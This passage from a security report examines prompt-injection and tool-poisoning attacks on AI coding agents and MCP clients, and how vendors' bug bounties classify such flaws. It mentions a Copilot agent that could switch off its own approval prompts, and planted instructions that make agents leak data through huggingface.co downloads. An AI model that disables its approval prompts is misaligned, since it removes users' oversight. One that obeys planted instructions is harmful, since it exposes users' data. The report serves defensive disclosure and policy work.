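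The threat model assumes that the attacker already runs or controls a tool server, that the user may unknowingly connect to it, and that users tend to approve its actions without looking closely. These assumptions are sensible for finding weaknesses in the programs that connect to such servers. The last one also has some support, because in two of these programs the user must scroll sideways in the approval prompt to see every detail of an action. An attacker can therefore put stolen credentials where few people will look.

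But the score of 46.5 is not an estimate of the danger to an ordinary MCP user. An earlier survey that Huang and colleagues cite found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. If a company let its staff connect only to servers it had written, the first assumption would usually be false and the company would learn very little from the score.

The study's tests are more helpful for comparing configurations. The team tested seven client programs, six of them with the same model, and found that some resisted the attacks better than others. Five did not check tool descriptions for hidden instructions before passing them to the model. This weakness is in the software as shipped, and a user can respond to it by choosing another client.

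### What vendors accept as a flaw

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within a published scope. The vendor's staff then decide whether a report describes a vulnerability or intended behaviour. The table compares how vendors have treated cases from earlier in the report and two Claude Code flaws. These individual decisions show which configurations each vendor has taken responsibility for in practice, but they are not statements of bounty scope.

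| Vendor | Repaired as a flaw | Treated as intended, or left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Default lists that approved too much; a project that turned on bypass mode before the user trusted it | Programs that start after the user trusts a folder; attacks that auto mode fails to stop |
| OpenAI | Data theft through apps the user had connected to ChatGPT | Full access in Codex, which OpenAI marks as not recommended |
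| Microsoft | EchoLeak; a Copilot agent that could turn off its own approval prompts | An Outlook protection that works only if the organisation labels outside senders |
| GitHub | Agent edits to sensitive files without asking | Skipping all permission prompts, which GitHub recommends for autonomous work |
| ServiceNow | – | Agents that recruit one another under default settings |

Anthropic's decisions fit its rule for trusted folders, which depends on whether the user had agreed. The user had not agreed in the case of the over-broad list of safe commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes another flaw, from June 2026, in which the user had not agreed. Claude Code's page-fetching tool was pre-approved for all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models. A planted instruction could make the agent request particular files from the attacker's pages there, and the attacker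 could then read information from the site's public download counts. The attack worked under default settings, without an approval prompt.

Anthropic reasoned similarly about a failed safeguard in its reply to Rehberger about auto mode. By that reasoning, a successful attack on a check does not violate a security guarantee if the check is only a best effort.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent even though the user first had to connect Gmail, which shows that a vendor may accept a flaw as valid even when it depends on an opt-in. Microsoft likewise fixed a flaw in the Copilot agent that depended on an experimental setting, which the agent could switch on by itself.

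The Word attack that Måløy reported does not fit neatly into either category. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw, but it had no CVE number, so a customer who tracks flaws by CVE number would not have known that it existed.

### Requiring a success rate

A vendor that pays for prompt injections also has to decide how reliable an attack must be. Its staff need to reproduce the attack, and the number of attempts this takes rises quickly as the success rate falls. A tester needs five independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once if it succeeds half the time, and 149 if it succeeds 2% of the time. Without a minimum success rate, researchers could also run a weak attack hundreds of times and submit the one success.

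The drawback of a minimum success rate is that it favours attacks that work on the first try. Suppose a programme requires success in at least half of all attempts. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker who sends ten emails would have a 65% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. A fairer rule would set the threshold over a realistic number of attempts for each route. An attacker can easily send a hundred emails, but may get only one chance to have a developer open a malicious project.

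### The case for and against excluding settings

Vendors have good reasons to exclude some configurations. A vendor learns nothing new from a report that an agent in bypass mode ran a planted command, and the only complete fix would be to remove a feature some people need. If vendors paid for such reports, researchers would submit many of them, and staff would have less time for flaws that affect everyone. Clear exclusions also let researchers know in advance what is worth their effort.

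The argument weakens when the vendor has encouraged the setting, as GitHub has in Copilot CLI. It weakens further when many people use the setting, because the excluded flaws may then account for most of the successful attacks.

Exclusions can also go out of date. If Anthropic had closed a report about auto mode in July 2026 because the setting was optional, the same attack would have worked against the default a few weeks later, and the researcher would have had little reason to resubmit the report. A vendor that makes an optional setting the default should therefore reopen any reports it closed because the setting was optional.

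Much of the dispute comes from using one decision to settle both whether to pay for a report and whether to tell customers about the attack. Payment should depend on whether the report told the vendor something useful, while disclosure should depend on how many customers are exposed and whether they can do anything about it. A vendor could decline to pay for an attack that needs a discouraged setting and still publish the conditions, the success rate and the setting that stops it. CVSS 3.1 already allows separate base scores for different versions and platforms of a product, and the same practice would work for different permission modes. An administrator could then look up the score for the mode that the company's developers use.
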